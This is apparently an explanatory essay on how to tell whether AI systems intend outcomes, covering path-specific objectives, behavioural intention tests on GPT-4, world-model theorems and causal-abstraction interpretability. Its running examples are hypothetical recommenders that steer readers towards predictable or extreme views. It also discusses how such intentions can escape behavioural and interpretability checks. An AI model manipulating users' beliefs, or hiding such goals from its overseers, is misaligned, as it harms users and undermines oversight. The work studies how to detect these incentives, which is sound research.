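A quick check of the diagram can rule out an incentive to control *X*. An agent can have one only if arrows lead from its action to *X* and from *X* to its utility. As *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) notes, an agent can never gain by controlling something that has no path to its utility. Ward and colleagues prove that intention requires the same path.

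If the diagram is right and has no such path, the agent can't intend to influence *X*. *Agent Incentives* shows that leaving out a real arrow from *X* to the utility can hide an incentive. But if there is a path, we know only that some agent in some version of the set-up would intend to influence *X*. The path through being hooked exists for both recommenders above.

Farquhar and colleagues use the path test to design safer training. In their simplest example, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream. The long way round earns a reward of 1, because the ice cream has melted by the time the agent arrives. The short way would earn 10, but someone is standing on the path. The agent can push this person into the river, which earns no reward itself but clears the path.

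An ordinary agent barges the person into the river, takes the short way and earns 10. The designers could prevent this with a penalty of 11 for barging, which would leave the agent with −1 and make the long way better. That works here because everyone agrees people shouldn't be in the river. The approach is meant instead for delicate states, such as political views, where nobody can write the penalty.

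Farquhar and colleagues instead calculate the reward as if the person will stay where they are now. Barging then gains the agent nothing, because the short way counts as blocked even after the person has gone into the river. So the agent takes the long way, although nobody has told it that barging is bad.

This is an example of a *path-specific objective*, which rewards an action only for effects that don't pass through the delicate state. To calculate it, designers fill in the values that the delicate state would have had under some default behaviour. They can get these values by simulating a policy they trust, using a rule for how the state usually changes, or assuming it stays the same. The values mustn't depend on what the agent does, or the agent will again have an incentive to influence the state. When an action has effects over several steps, designers can't tell from experiments alone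 how much of the reward came through each path, so they need a simulation or further assumptions.

The agent can still affect the delicate state by accident. Farquhar and colleagues also considered an agent that acts at random a tenth of the time and so occasionally knocks the person into the river. The calculation then starts from the person's new position, so the short path counts as open, and the agent deliberately takes it. The agent never pushes anyone in order to clear the path, but it sometimes leaves a person in the river and benefits from it.

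In Farquhar and colleagues' larger recommender simulation, removing the incentive also slowed the drift without stopping it. All three ways of filling in users' preferences did about equally well over 100 runs, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. But an accurate recommender shows people the same topics more often, and the simulated users grew keener on whatever they saw, so good recommendations caused drift even without an incentive to do so. The researchers suggest that real systems could have a similar problem if the articles that most interest a reader, given their current views, also radicalise them.

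### Agents as systems that would adapt

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use a similar test to decide whether something is an agent at all. They count a system as an agent when it would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent by this test, because it wouldn't change size if the pipe were wider. A company that sets its prices to maximise profit is one, because it would set different prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

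"Discovering Agents" illustrates its method with a mouse on ice, which can try to go left or right. The mouse goes the way it chose 75 per cent of the time and slips the other way 25 per cent of the time. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time, so the mouse gets it 70 per cent of the time by heading right and 30 per cent by heading left. If we usually put the cheese on the left and let the mouse learn this, it will start heading left. It will also start heading left if the cheese stays mostly on the right but we make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually slips the wrong way.

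This shows that the mouse responds to both the ice and the cheese, but not which it cares about for its own sake. To find out, we can make its chance of getting cheese independent of where it ends up. It will then stop adapting to the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that experiments like these can identify every decision and goal in a system, given some strong assumptions, including that every agent always responds optimally to the changes.

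The mouse also needs a chance to learn about each change. If we move the cheese once without warning, the mouse will go the usual way, which tells us nothing about what it wants. This matters for machines that no longer learn. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, so by this definition the thermostat isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues likewise conclude that in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, the training process is an agent but the policy it produces generally isn't, because nothing changes that policy after training.

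Dividing a system into parts can also hide what it is doing. In a common type of reinforcement learning, an *actor* chooses the actions that a *critic* rates most highly, while the critic is trained only to predict rewards accurately. If we treat the critic as the only agent, the path test finds no incentive to influence the world, even though the actor and critic together clearly do try to influence it. Kenton and colleagues find the missing incentive by treating the whole system as one agent.

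They also find a weakness in one way of building something like System C. An earlier proposal was to reward a recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of for the user's real clicks. In the diagram, the user's changed opinions then have no path to the reward. But if engineers fit the model to past data from real users, a difference in how people respond to what they read would change the data, and so the model and the recommender trained on it. The recommender would therefore adapt to how it influences people, which Kenton and colleagues regard as a sign of goal-directed influence. They suspect that the original proposal was meant for another kind of user model, but the diagram doesn't show which kind is used. The path test is reliable only if the rules for everything except the agents' decisions are independent of one another.

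### Trying the test on trained systems

It is hard to find out what an AI system believes or how it values outcomes. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a second, purely behavioural definition, based on Kenton and colleagues' account of agents. Instead of asking whether another policy would be just as good for the system, they fix the outcome and see whether the system changes its policy. If it does, it behaviourally intended the outcome. (The rules about minimal sets still apply.)

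Ward and colleagues first applied this test to other researchers' results from CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to collect a coin, normally at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of an agent trained on normal levels, the agent carried on to the end of the level. So getting the coin was not, by itself, its reason for going to the end. Another agent, trained on levels with coins in many different places, did not go on to the end when the coin was in front of it, so Ward and colleagues conclude that it did intend to get the coin. They admit that a full test would have to check every set of outcomes that includes the coin, which isn't feasible.

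Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, an older OpenAI language model, changing the prompt to guarantee certain outcomes. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, the model told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that the model had intended to get the user medical help.

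In another test, they told the model to make the user say "banana", and it began to hint at a long yellow fruit. If the user had already mentioned a banana, the model stopped hinting, but if the user had mentioned an apple, it kept hinting. This control shows that the model wasn't just reacting to the name of any fruit. When they told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it tried to get the user to say "monkey" first and then went back to "banana".

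Ward and colleagues show one exchange for each version of the prompt and don't report how often the model behaved the same way. The model's answers can depend on small details of wording, so a single changed answer is weak evidence that the model was responding to the outcome rather than the wording.

Another of their examples shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive. When the user added that they already knew how to make it, and named the explosive in English, the model refused. Taken literally, the test implies that the model had translated the text so that the user would know how to make an explosive. Perhaps it hadn't recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, much as Louis didn't recognise his uncle. Or it may have recognised this from the start, and the added sentence made it give more weight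 to avoiding harm. On either explanation, the added sentence did more than guarantee that the user would know how to make the explosive.

### When behaviour and reasons come apart

Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural definition agrees with the original one under two conditions. The agent must be *robustly optimal*, meaning that it chooses the best policy however we change its environment. It must also depart from the alternative policy only when it gains by doing so.

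The test relies on the agent being optimal. Suppose an agent gives up its policy when we fix an outcome at the value that policy would have produced. Fixing the outcome doesn't make the old policy any worse, and an optimal agent would switch only to a policy that is at least as good. So fixing the outcome must have made the new policy as good as the old one, which is what the original definition requires. A system that makes mistakes might switch for no good reason, and we would then wrongly credit it with an intention.

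The other condition deals with ties. Suppose the gardener who waters her plants to make them grow finds watering neither pleasant nor tiresome. If the plants were certain to grow anyway, she would have no reason to continue or stop. She might carry on out of habit, and the behavioural test would then miss her intention.

The behavioural test also assumes that we and the agent have the same causal model of the world. Ward and colleagues cite *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) as evidence that behaviour can reveal the agent's model. One of the paper's algorithms mixes two changes to the environment in different proportions to find the point at which the agent changes its decision. An experimenter can use these points to work out which causal relationships the agent's choices respond to. But this again requires an agent that responds optimally, or nearly so, and it is unclear how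 far language models do. Ward and colleagues call GPT-4 "arguably" approximately optimal, but list this assumption among their limitations.

Even for a perfect agent, the answer can depend on how we describe the outcomes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop of track, where it will hit one man and stop. If our model has separate variables for hitting the man and killing him, the person who diverts the trolley intends to hit him but not to kill him, because hitting him is enough to stop the trolley. If the model has a single variable for both, the person intends to kill him. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the single variable is appropriate for someone who can't imagine the man surviving.

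The news site has the same problem if the most predictable readers are also the most extreme. If we treat predictability and extremism separately, a recommender may intend to make its readers predictable while making them extreme only as a side effect. If we treat them as one thing, it intends both. Many people would say the distinction hardly matters if the recommender can foresee that its readers will become extreme. In law, too, if someone bombs a plane to collect insurance on it, the passengers' deaths may count as *indirectly* intended because they were almost certain. Ward and colleagues' definition covers only direct intent, so it doesn't capture everything a designer or a court might care about.

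### Sorting the three recommenders

System C, the easiest of the three recommenders to judge, chooses articles for the clicks they would get from readers who still held their original views. If we guarantee that readers' views will drift anyway, the expected clicks stay the same, and so do C's choices. So C doesn't intend the drift, however much of it C causes. This conclusion assumes that the model used to predict clicks doesn't adapt to C's influence on readers.

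System A forecasts readers' views and picks the articles that would make them most predictable. If readers were certain to become predictable whatever they read, any sequence of articles would be as good as the one A picks now. So A intends to make them predictable. But its behaviour might not show this intent. If A's model of its readers is no longer being updated, and nothing in their reading histories reveals that they will become predictable anyway, A will make the same forecasts and show the same articles as before. Engineers who looked only at its choices would wrongly conclude that it doesn't intend to make readers predictable.

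System B shows articles by reflex. If the engineers fix the views that readers will eventually hold but leave their recent reading histories unchanged, B receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs, so it fails the behavioural test. The original definition doesn't help much either, because it refers to what the agent believes and values, and B has no model of the world or utility function.

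The answer may change if we include B's training. If readers became predictable whatever they read, reflexes that push them towards predictability would earn no extra reward, so training would not favour them. A version of B trained in that world from the start would probably lack most of these reflexes, unless they also attracted clicks in some other way. The training process therefore adapts when we guarantee the outcome, so B together with its training does intend to make readers predictable.

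Restarting the training from scratch matters because, if the engineers only continued training the existing B in the new world, its reflexes would no longer be useful but might do no harm. B could then keep them, just as the gardener keeps watering, and the engineers would see no change.

It makes sense to say that the reasons for B's behaviour lie in its training and that B itself has none, so the counterfactual view does not simply class the behaviour as deliberate or not. Placing the reasons in training fits ordinary speech fairly well, because we would hesitate to call a reflex deliberate even if we knew what it was for. It also fits Kenton and colleagues' remark that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. Anyone who calls B's behaviour deliberate, or denies that it is, should say whether they are including the training.

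Language models are harder to classify. Their weights stay fixed during use, as B's do, but they can respond to new information in a prompt about what their actions will achieve. Ward and colleagues treat a meaningful change in a model's answer as a change of policy, though they admit it is unclear how well these terms apply. One could equally say that the model has a single fixed policy for all prompts and only its input has changed. B's output can also change when a reader's history changes, so engineers who count any new output as an adaptation may find that B passes the test after all.

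For all three recommenders, the engineers should begin with experiments on the environment rather than a search for a stored goal. They will need simulated readers, because nobody can guarantee what real people will come to believe. A transparency tool can then show whether the recommender has detected the change. If a probe finds that A's forecasts haven't changed, the engineers can't infer anything about its intentions from its unchanged choices. They could overwrite the forecasts so that every sequence appears to lead to the same predictable views, and see whether A still prefers the angry articles. They can't do this with B, which makes no forecasts, so they would need a second training run.

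## How much behaviour reveals about internal machinery

To find out what a recommender is optimising for, watching what it does costs much less than a second training run. Capable behaviour limits what machinery could be behind it, but not so tightly that anything behaving like System A in enough situations must contain forecasts and a search. If the limits were that tight, watching might be enough, and the interpretive and mechanistic views would agree about nearly every real system.

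### Tables and reflexes

Ned Block's machine, which looks up every reply in a list of possible conversations, behaves intelligently without any of the usual machinery. Nobody could build it, because the list would be too long. Suppose a recommender's only input is whether the reader opened each of the last 20 articles. There are 2²⁰ possible histories, or about a million, and a phone could store a recommendation for each. With 300 articles, there are 2³⁰⁰ histories, or about 10⁹⁰. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so the table would need about ten billion entries for every atom.

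The problem gets worse the longer a system runs, because a lookup table needs a row for every sequence of observations. Alex Altair points out in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024) that the number of these sequences grows exponentially with time. Training couldn't fill in such a table either, as Hubinger argued, so a recommender that does well on histories that weren't in its training data must be doing something other than looking up stored answers.

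The recommender could still be System B, because a reflex usually depends on only a few inputs. A rule that depends on 10 of the 300 articles has to cover 1,024 cases, so ten thousand such rules need about ten million entries, which a network with a billion parameters can easily store. If the recommender chooses what to show next by a vote among the rules, it has an answer for every one of the 10⁹⁰ histories. The arithmetic rules out machines that store every answer separately, but not machines that combine many small rules.

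According to *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026), a language model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contains sufficiently similar tasks. This implies that a task's rarity, as opposed to its difficulty, should predict failure better for models than for people. One test would be to change the rules of chess slightly and see whether models' play worsens more than people's. But the theory is hard to refute while "sufficiently similar" remains vague, because its defenders can look for a resemblance whenever a model solves something new.

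A search could also consist of many small rules, so finding such rules in a network wouldn't show that it contains no search. One reply to *LLMs as Giant Lookup-Tables of Shallow Circuits*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, says that a language model can make a decision in an early layer at one word and use it in later layers at later words, so its steps can build on each other. Another reply compares the small circuits to logic gates, which can produce almost any behaviour if there are enough of them.

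### What an adaptable system has to know

Another way to connect behaviour and machinery is to prove that no system could behave in a certain way without certain knowledge. Conant and Ashby's "good regulator theorem" of 1970 is much weaker than the claim people often cite it to support, that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. As Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) explain in *General agents contain world models*, a controller that did the same thing in every situation could satisfy the theorem without having a model of anything.

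*Robust agents learn causal world models*, by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, has a stronger result about systems that keep doing well when someone changes their environment and tells them what has changed. An experimenter can learn what such a system has learned from the points at which its decision changes.

A system must classify each patient as infected or not infected, without seeing test results, and it scores a point for each correct answer. We tell it that a drug has cured a randomly chosen share of the patients, and gradually raise that share. The system classifies patients as infected until the share reaches 37.5 per cent, then switches to "not infected". If the system is optimal, the two answers must be equally good at that point, so half the patients are still infected. Since 62.5 per cent of the original infections remain, the original rate must have been 80 per cent.

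We can identify causes in a similar way. If we tell the system that everyone's water is now clean and the switching point moves, the water affects who gets infected. If we tell it that we have brought down everyone's fever and the switching point doesn't move, fever isn't a cause of infection.

Richens and Everitt prove that, in almost all decision problems of the kind they consider, tests like these recover a complete causal model of everything that affects the score, including variables the system never observes. If the system is slightly worse than optimal, the recovered model has errors roughly in proportion to the shortfall and may leave out weak causal links.

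The assumptions are demanding. The experimenter must know what the system is scored on, and the system must do nearly as well as possible after a very wide range of changes to every relevant variable. Its decisions also mustn't affect the environment that determines its score. This excludes any recommender that changes its readers, although Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases.

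Richens and colleagues drop that last restriction and vary the system's goals instead of its environment. The environment has a finite number of states and fixed rules, every state can be reached from every other, and the system can see which state the environment is in. Each goal may be a sequence of up to *n* sub-goals, and the system acts without randomness. For each goal, the system's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

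The proof works by offering the system a choice. Suppose we want to know how often an angry article makes an undecided reader take a side. We ask the system to show an undecided reader an angry article, return the reader to being undecided, and repeat this until it has made 100 attempts. The system must commit to one of two outcomes, that the reader takes a side at most *r* times or more than *r* times, and it succeeds if that outcome occurs. The goals are designed so that its actions reveal which outcome it chose. If an angry article works 30 per cent of the time, a perfect agent will choose "more than *r*" while *r* is below 30 and "at most *r*" from then on, so we can read the probability from the value of *r* at which it switches.

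For an imperfect agent the switching point is less exact, but if *P* is the true probability of some change and *P̂* is our estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If the probability is 30 per cent and the failure rate is 10 per cent, the estimate is within about 7 percentage points for an agent that can handle goals with 100 steps, and within about 2 points for one that can handle 1,000. Even an agent that fails most of the time must have learned an accurate model if it maintains its success rate over long enough sequences.

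Another test of the method used a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the assumptions of the theorem, but the method still recovered the environment's rules with a low average error. The error fell as the agents learned to pursue longer sequences of goals.

The result doesn't hold for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. Richens and colleagues prove that observing its choices can't put useful limits on the probabilities. A recommender trained only to get the next click might therefore do its job perfectly without a model of how readers change.

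*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that observe only part of their environment, and shows that less general agents also contain enough information to recover a world model. This makes the result more relevant to real systems, since no recommender can observe its readers' views directly.

### A model without a goal or a search

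*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use "world model" for many things, from video generators to learned simulators. Richens and colleagues use it specifically for the probabilities of what will happen next after each action in each state. Like System A's forecasts, a world model in this sense doesn't specify which outcomes are good.

The proof can't reveal an agent's goal, because the experimenter has to supply it. Richens and colleagues describe their result as the missing part of a set of three. Planning works out what to do from the environment and the goal. We can also try to work out an agent's goal from its actions and the environment. Their method works out the environment from the agent's goal and choices.

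Behaviour alone can't show that a system is running a search. Richens and colleagues say their theorem shows that an agent's policy encodes a model of its environment, not that the agent uses the model for planning. Their method for recovering the model uses only the agent's choices, so it would work just as well on an impossibly large table containing the same choices. They prove that the information must be there in some form, and a collection of reflexes might contain it too.

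The theorem applies even less directly to the news site, because System A and System B were both trained for one purpose and nobody gives them new goals. It applies much better to an assistant that follows many kinds of instructions. If the assistant does so reliably over many steps, we have good reason to think it has learned how its actions affect the world. We would still need other evidence to find out whether it was using that knowledge to win its users' approval.

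### Goals and mistakes

Even if we knew everything a recommender would do for every reader, we could explain its behaviour by many different goals. We can make different goals fit by assuming the system has strange beliefs, such as the belief we saw earlier in an inspector who will destroy it. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) instead change how rational they assume the system is. They were writing about machines that learn what people want by watching them, but their argument applies to any policy.

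A policy can be explained in two parts. A *reward function* specifies how good each action is in each situation, and a *planner*, which includes any mistakes and biases, turns the reward function into a policy.

Suppose a recommender can show a reader one of two articles. The angry one would make her 8 points more predictable, and the calm one 3 points. If its reward is predictability and its planner picks the highest reward, it shows her the angry article. It would make the same choice if the rewards were −8 and −3 and an "anti-planner" picked the lowest. The two versions make the same choices for any reader and any numbers, so we can describe the recommender as wanting predictable readers and being very good at getting them, or as wanting unpredictable readers and being so bad at it that it always makes the worst possible choice.

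Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By this measure, the two descriptions are about equally simple, because the second needs only a couple of extra minus signs. We therefore can't reject the second as more complicated, even though it sounds much more far-fetched.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that some useless explanations are among the simplest. For example, a planner could ignore its reward function and just output the observed policy. A sensible account of a person's behaviour would probably be longer, because it would have to specify the person's biases in detail, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need assumptions about what counts as reasonable, and that these can't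 come from observation alone. People often agree about one another's motives because they share many of these assumptions.

If an engineer gave the planner and the anti-planner a new reward function, the planner would pursue the new reward and the anti-planner would do the opposite. A mechanist might otherwise doubt that the two are really different, since both compare the articles by predictability and show the one that scores best. A planner that ignored its reward would carry on as before after the change, much as System B would. We can't distinguish these cases by observing the unaltered system, however long we watch.

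Arghal and colleagues note that experiments could in principle identify a system's goal if the system were rational, could see its whole environment and adapt perfectly to new ones, and could be tested in any environment we designed. They think language model agents are unlikely to meet these conditions.

### Predicting behaviour in new conditions

Designers might not mind which description is true as long as they can predict what the system will do next. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that such prediction can be impossible even under generous assumptions. They suppose that a system has a causal model of the world, that it always does what is best according to that model, that we know its goal, and that it correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in its training environment.

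One example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. In training, the first treatment works for 40 per cent of patients and the second for 60 per cent. The AI then gets patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a certain level. Only 40 per cent of the training patients had that level, and nothing in the data shows how the others would have responded to the treatments at that level. According to one causal model that fits all the data, the second treatment will now work for 80 per cent of patients and the first for 20 per cent. According to another that fits equally well, the first will work for 80 per cent and the second for 40 per cent. We don't know which model the AI has learned, so we can't tell which treatment it will choose.

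If we know exactly what has changed in a system's environment, we can sometimes rule out a decision it might make, and this is easier when the new conditions were common in training. We can also narrow the range of possible decisions by observing the system in several environments. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if we know only that something has changed, we can't rule out any decision, whatever the system did in training.

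The paper then relaxes the assumption that we know the AI's goal. In the original example, the AI could believe the second treatment was worse than the first by at most 0.4, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible difference. Suppose instead that it pursues its own idea of health, which agrees with the official measure at least 90 per cent of the time when a patient is healthy by that measure. It could then believe the second treatment was worse by as much as 0.64. If we know nothing about how the two ideas of health are related, the limit rises to 1, and we have learned nothing about the AI's preference.

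Some questions about an AI's intent cannot be answered from its behaviour. Bellot and colleagues say that an AI intends to be fair if, according to its own model, changing a person's group would not change the expected result. They prove that its behaviour alone can never show that it intends to be unfair in this sense, because some model in which it is fair will always fit that behaviour.

These findings are compatible with the theorems about world models, because the observers in the two cases have very different amounts of evidence. An experimenter who can give a system any goal, or make any change to its surroundings, can learn a great deal about its world model, and much more than someone who watches it do one job in one place. The news site's engineers are in the second position, and simulated readers help them only to the extent that the simulation includes the right changes.

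### Does training favour search?

Behaviour might make some internal machinery likely even if it doesn't require it. LessWrong's *Agent-Structure Problem* page describes the problem as whether systems that behave like agents must have an internal structure that makes them agentic, which usually involves some kind of search. Scott Garrabrant posed a version of this question in 2019.

Altair's 2024 post outlines a possible way to infer a program's structure from its behaviour. Its working hypothesis is that an agent has a model of the world, a part that plans, and a representation of what it values. We would run a large collection of possible programs in many environments, then discard those that perform badly and those with very long descriptions, the latter to exclude lookup tables. Altair hopes to prove that the remaining programs have more and more of this structure as we run them for longer,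 demand better performance, and reduce the maximum description length.

The environments have to be varied enough for this to work. In mazes without loops, a program that always follows the left-hand wall will reach the exit every time, though it has no model and no plan. The limit on program length also has to allow at least one good program. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* presents no theorem, and says that even the conjecture lacks a precise statement. It also considers that some programs might perform perfectly in the long run without any agent structure.

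*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* divides the problem into smaller conjectures. One is that a system which tends to achieve its goal will contain explicit optimisation. The paper leaves open whether a "grab-bag" of heuristics could reliably achieve complicated goals in diverse environments. If so, the conjecture would be false for the systems that worry people most.

One reason to expect search is the argument by Hubinger and his colleagues that a general method takes less space than separate solutions to many problems. The world-model theorems add to this case because they imply that a system trained to reach many goals has to learn how the world works. Richens and colleagues point out that an accurate model can be used to find good policies for any well-defined objective. Once training has produced the model, a planner that uses it may be a fairly small addition.

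Gradient descent has to reach a planner by small steps. Adding one more reflex usually helps a little immediately, but half of a search procedure may not help until the other half is in place. Someone who expects search can reply that a crude forecast might also be useful, and that training could improve it gradually. Modern networks are also large enough to hold inefficient solutions, so a limit on length that excludes tables with 10⁹⁰ entries still allows ten million small rules.

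People in this debate also use "search" to mean different things. Some mean trying out many options and scoring each one. Others mean any general method that takes a problem and returns a good solution. They point out that people solving hard problems consider only a few complete solutions, because they spend most of their time on analogies and smaller problems. Critics reply that this definition would count almost any problem-solving as search. Training could plausibly favour general problem-solving without favouring the kind of search that System A runs.

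Networks probably differ in whether they search through options before acting, because varied tasks favour search and a need for speed favours responding without it. Researchers have found planning inside some trained networks, so training can produce it, but that doesn't show whether a particular recommender plans.

### Watching A and B

The engineers can still learn something by opening the news site in a country that is new to both recommenders. Suppose they think A and B are equally likely, and estimate that A would steer the new readers successfully eight times in ten and B one time in ten. Success would make the odds 8 to 1 in favour of A. Failure would make them 4.5 to 1 in favour of B, though the recommender could still be A with a bad model of the new readers.

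Now suppose the recommender's training covered readers in forty other countries. B might have learned reflexes that work nearly everywhere, and succeed six times out of ten. The same success would then give odds of only 4 to 3 in favour of A, and it wouldn't show whether the recommender was optimising for predictable readers or only for their clicks.

Behaviour is better evidence of a system's internal machinery when we know what its training left out. This is easy enough to find out for a recommender trained on one country's readers. But when a language model has been trained on much of the internet, it is hard to find a test that we can be sure is new to it. A large collection of heuristics will also look most like a search in the systems trained on the most data.

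## Whether internal search and its goal are objective facts about a network

If we can't be sure that any test of behaviour is new to a system, we can look inside it instead. On the mechanistic view, we should find a definite answer there, because whether a system optimises for X depends on its machinery and not on how we describe it. But "this network is searching for predictable readers" makes two claims, that the network runs a search and that the search is for predictable readers. There are arguments that the truth of both claims depends on how we describe the network.

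### Stones that run programs

Suppose a program forecasts how predictable a reader would become after an angry article, makes the same forecast for a calm one, and shows the article with the higher forecast. Suppose also that a stone warms in the sun from 20 degrees to 21 and then 22. If we call 20 degrees "making the first forecast", 21 degrees "making the second" and 22 degrees "showing the angry article", the stone has gone through every step of the program in the right order.

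Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) used arguments like this against loose accounts of what it takes to run a program. Searle's best-known example was the wall behind him. He thought some pattern of moving molecules in it would match the steps of a word processor. If we may match physical states to program steps however we like, every complicated object runs every program, and saying that a recommender runs a search doesn't distinguish it from any other complicated object.

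David Chalmers replied that a program determines what would have happened with a different input, as well as the steps that did happen. For another reader, the program would have made different forecasts and perhaps shown the calm article. We matched the stone's temperatures to the program afterwards, so the match covers only the steps that occurred. Chalmers also wanted each of the program's variables to correspond to a separate part of the object, and the stone doesn't have separate parts that hold the first and second forecasts.

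*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that Putnam and Searle attacked theories that placed very few limits on the matching. Philosophers have generally assumed that stricter demands about causes and counterfactuals would defeat such arguments.

### Swapping one forecast for another

Interpretability researchers now use a test that has much the same requirements as Chalmers's. A simple algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of a network if we can match the algorithm's variables to the network's internal states so that changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching state.

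Suppose we think a recommender runs the three-step program. For Anna, the program's forecasts are 8 for the angry article and 3 for the calm one, so it shows her the angry one. For Ben, they are 2 and 5, so it shows him the calm one. We run the network on Anna's history, but overwrite the state that we think holds the angry article's forecast with the same state from Ben's run. The program would now compare 2 with 3 and choose the calm article. If we overwrite only the calm article's forecast, the program would compare 8 with 5 and still choose the angry article. We check whether the network makes the same choices, and repeat this for many pairs of readers. The share of swaps in which the network and the program choose the same article is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

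System B should fail this test, because it chooses by reflex and has no forecast for the calm article that we could swap separately. So the test seems to make exactly the distinction that the mechanistic view requires.

However, we first have to find the states to swap, and a single neuron rarely holds a whole forecast. Researchers therefore use an *alignment map*, a reversible function that turns a layer's activations into a new set of numbers. They then match the algorithm's variables to some of those numbers. If the map is linear, each new number is a weighted sum of activations, but a non-linear map can combine the activations in much more complicated ways.

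*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that the test excludes almost nothing if we allow any reversible map. Any algorithm for a task will then match any network that performs the task, provided four conditions hold. The possible inputs must be countable, as strings of text are. No layer may lose information about the input, and every layer must be able to lead to every output. The network must also have enough parts, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.

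Roughly, the proof works because a layer that loses no information has a different state for each input, so its state identifies the input. A complicated enough map can use that state to compute the values the algorithm's variables would have for that input, and relabel the state with those values. When a swap calls for a particular output, the map only has to lead to some state that produces it.

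Suppose System B shows every reader the same article as System A would, and both systems meet these conditions. If the maps are unrestricted, B passes the test for running A's search. The mechanistic view would then have to treat the two systems alike because they behave alike, which it was meant to avoid.

Sutter and his co-authors found that such maps can also be learned in practice. They used Pythia, a family of openly available language models, and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm they tested has one internal variable, the order in which the two names appear. With a non-linear map, it perfectly matched models of every size while their weights were still random. The two smallest models never learned the task.

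In another experiment, a small network had to decide whether two pairs of objects were alike, meaning that both pairs matched or neither did. Here too, non-linear maps reached over 80 per cent accuracy on networks with random weights. But for an algorithm that begins by copying the first object, accuracy stayed at around 50 per cent with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their non-linear map wasn't powerful enough to find the match. So under their assumptions, any algorithm can in principle be matched to any network, but the maps that researchers can train don't yet find a match in every case.

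"How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation" reaches the same conclusion about its own account of running an algorithm, and says the conclusion plausibly applies to all the causal accounts philosophers had previously suggested. Chalmers's demand for separate parts would block this result if a "part" had to be a neuron or a group of neurons. But that definition would also exclude many genuine cases, because trained networks often spread a piece of information across neurons that also have other functions.

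### When the map does the work

If we can map a network that has learned nothing onto an algorithm for keeping track of names, the algorithm must have come from the map. Similarly, a long enough codebook would let us "translate" a telephone directory into *Hamlet*, even though the directory doesn't contain the play. The natural response is to restrict which maps are allowed.

The results for Pythia suggest that this helps. A linear map came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and its accuracy during training roughly followed the model's performance. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most powerful non-linear map matched it almost perfectly from the start. A non-linear map did badly on names that hadn't appeared in its training data. So engineers at the news site could reject many false matches by trying the same kind of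 map on an untrained copy of the recommender, and by testing every map on readers who weren't in its training data.

But we need a reason to choose one restriction over another. Researchers often use linear maps because they assume that networks encode information linearly, but there is growing evidence that networks encode some concepts in other ways. If System A encodes its forecasts in one of these other ways, a linear map might miss them, and the engineers would wrongly conclude that A doesn't search. If they avoid this mistake by allowing more powerful maps, they may find forecasts in System B that aren't there. Sutter and his co-authors lean towards the linear assumption for Pythia but say they can't justify this formally. Their linear maps sometimes did better at the task than the network itself, which suggests that even a linear map can supply some of the answer.

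*Parasite Features* (2026) supports this suspicion by showing that even linear maps can link causally unrelated features of a network so that they imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. In one task, a map found a pathway by which the gender of a sentence's subject seemed to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Maps limited to rotations avoided some such errors but failed at tasks that needed more flexibility. The paper recommends using more flexible maps when simple ones fail, then checking carefully that the pathways they find are genuine.

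A good match may also leave open where in the network the search takes place. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement between a network and an algorithm under corresponding interventions need not show where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables. Locating them requires the stricter condition that each variable corresponds to its own block of the network.

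It seems reasonable to count the map as part of the description when measuring its length. The search is a real pattern in the network if "it compares forecasts" and a short map can together replace an enormous list of what the network does under every swap, but not if the map is as long as the list. This is essentially Dennett's test for stripes in a picture, applied to activations instead of behaviour. A mechanist who adopts it still interprets the system, but has much more evidence than its outputs and so can rule out many more false descriptions.

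### Many explanations of one small network

More than one good explanation may meet even strict criteria. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined networks small enough to list the possible explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on.

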